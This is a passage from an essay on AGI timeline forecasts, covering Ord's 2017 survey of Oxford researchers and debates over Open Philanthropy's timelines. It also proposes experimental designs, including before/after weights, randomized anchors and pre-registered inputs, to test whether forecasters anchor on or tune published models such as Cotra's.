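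Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, responded there to the part of the charge about effective altruists. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival, to draw their probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. The eight medians, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034.

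Ord's record is better evidence of past beliefs than anyone's memory, because the participants drew the curves three years before Cotra's report and without copying each other. It shows that medians well before 2050 were common in at least one influential Oxford group. It doesn't show who controlled funding, because the institute did not make Open Philanthropy's grants.

Public statements may also be a poor guide to private beliefs. One commenter recalled a confidential 2018 talk where about two people who worked closely with the foundation wanted to take short timelines seriously. They asked for secrecy because they feared that publicity would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that "no single institutional view exists" at the foundation on superintelligence.

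The two sides were also answering different questions, since Yudkowsky asked which people had power and Shlegeris described which possibilities affected decisions. A funder whose median forecast is 2050 can spend most of its money preparing for transformative AI in 2035 and still give applicants the impression that they must take 2050 seriously. The 2016 essay is good evidence that early dates mattered to the foundation's plans, and Yudkowsky's recollection is some evidence of what applicants heard. Neither shows which grants Open Philanthropy would have made if the median in Cotra's report had been 2035. Internal memos that tied specific grants to dates would help, as would a comparison of grants made before and after Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022.

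### How to measure influence

The simplest improvement would be for people to record a forecast before they read a model and another one afterwards. If b is a reader's median before, a is the median afterwards and m is now the model's median, the weight the reader gave the model is

**w = (a − b) ÷ (m − b)**

A reader who moves from 2035 to 2038 after seeing a model that gives 2050 has moved 3 of the 15 years toward the model, a weight of 0.2. The measure is useless for someone like Alexander, whose earlier median was so close to the model's that the calculation divides by almost zero. The study also needs a comparison group that doesn't read the model, because news can move everyone's forecasts in the meantime.

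Repeated surveys of the same people make it practical to test whether an anchor changes their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared the forecasts of 49 researchers who had answered the same wording in 2016 and 2019, and found that the forecasts had moved later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of experts and skilled forecasters who are surveyed every month. The organisers could send a model to half of the panel between two surveys.

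Forecasters who want to keep their views private could still leave a record. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they could not share. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Other people can't recover the text from it, but if the author later reveals the text, anyone can check that it matches.

Comparing people's forecasts before and after they read a report can't show whether the number anchored them or the argument persuaded them. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to randomly vary the model output that people see. Cotra's report allows this without deception, because its median is about 2040 under her aggressive settings and about 2090 under her conservative ones. One group could read the report with the first result and another with the second. Two more groups could see only the year 2040 or 2090 and be told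 clearly that it was drawn at random. Any difference between the last two groups' forecasts would be the anchoring effect. If the first two groups' forecasts differed by much more, the excess would come from readers treating the result as information.

The eight medians in Ord's exercise have a standard deviation of about 18 years. With that much spread, the experiment would need about 50 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real ten-year difference, and about 200 per group for a five-year one. Recording each person's median beforehand would reduce these numbers considerably, because most of the spread comes from disagreements people had before they read the report.

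Testing for tuning requires a different design. Forecasters could write down every input, with reasons, and the date they expect the model to give, then deposit the list before anyone runs the model. Hobbhahn came close to this when he listed his disagreements with Cotra before working out which way they would move the result. A stricter version would ask separate specialists for each input, so that none of them could steer the result. The superforecasters whose answers Hadshar put into Cotra's model were in roughly that position, and the model's output was 2090, far from the 2060 they gave for "advanced AI". Untuned inputs will often produce such mismatches, so a forecaster whose models always match their intuitions has reason to suspect tuning.

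Another test is whether people's forecasts move when a published model is corrected. Some evidence comes from December 2025, when the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The median in Lifland's version and his own median for automating coding both shifted to dates about two years later. The gap between them stayed roughly the same, as it would if he started from the model and adjusted. This evidence is imperfect because the milestone changed slightly and Lifland chose many of the new settings himself.

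Correcting a programming error would be a better test, since nobody chooses an error to suit an opinion. The forecaster could fix the error without changing anything else, publish the new output, and then restate their own median. If the median moves by a similar amount whether the correction makes the model's date earlier or later, the model is probably influencing it. If the median moves only in the direction the forecaster already favoured, or if the forecaster soon changes other inputs in a way that restores the old date, their intuition is probably determining the forecast.
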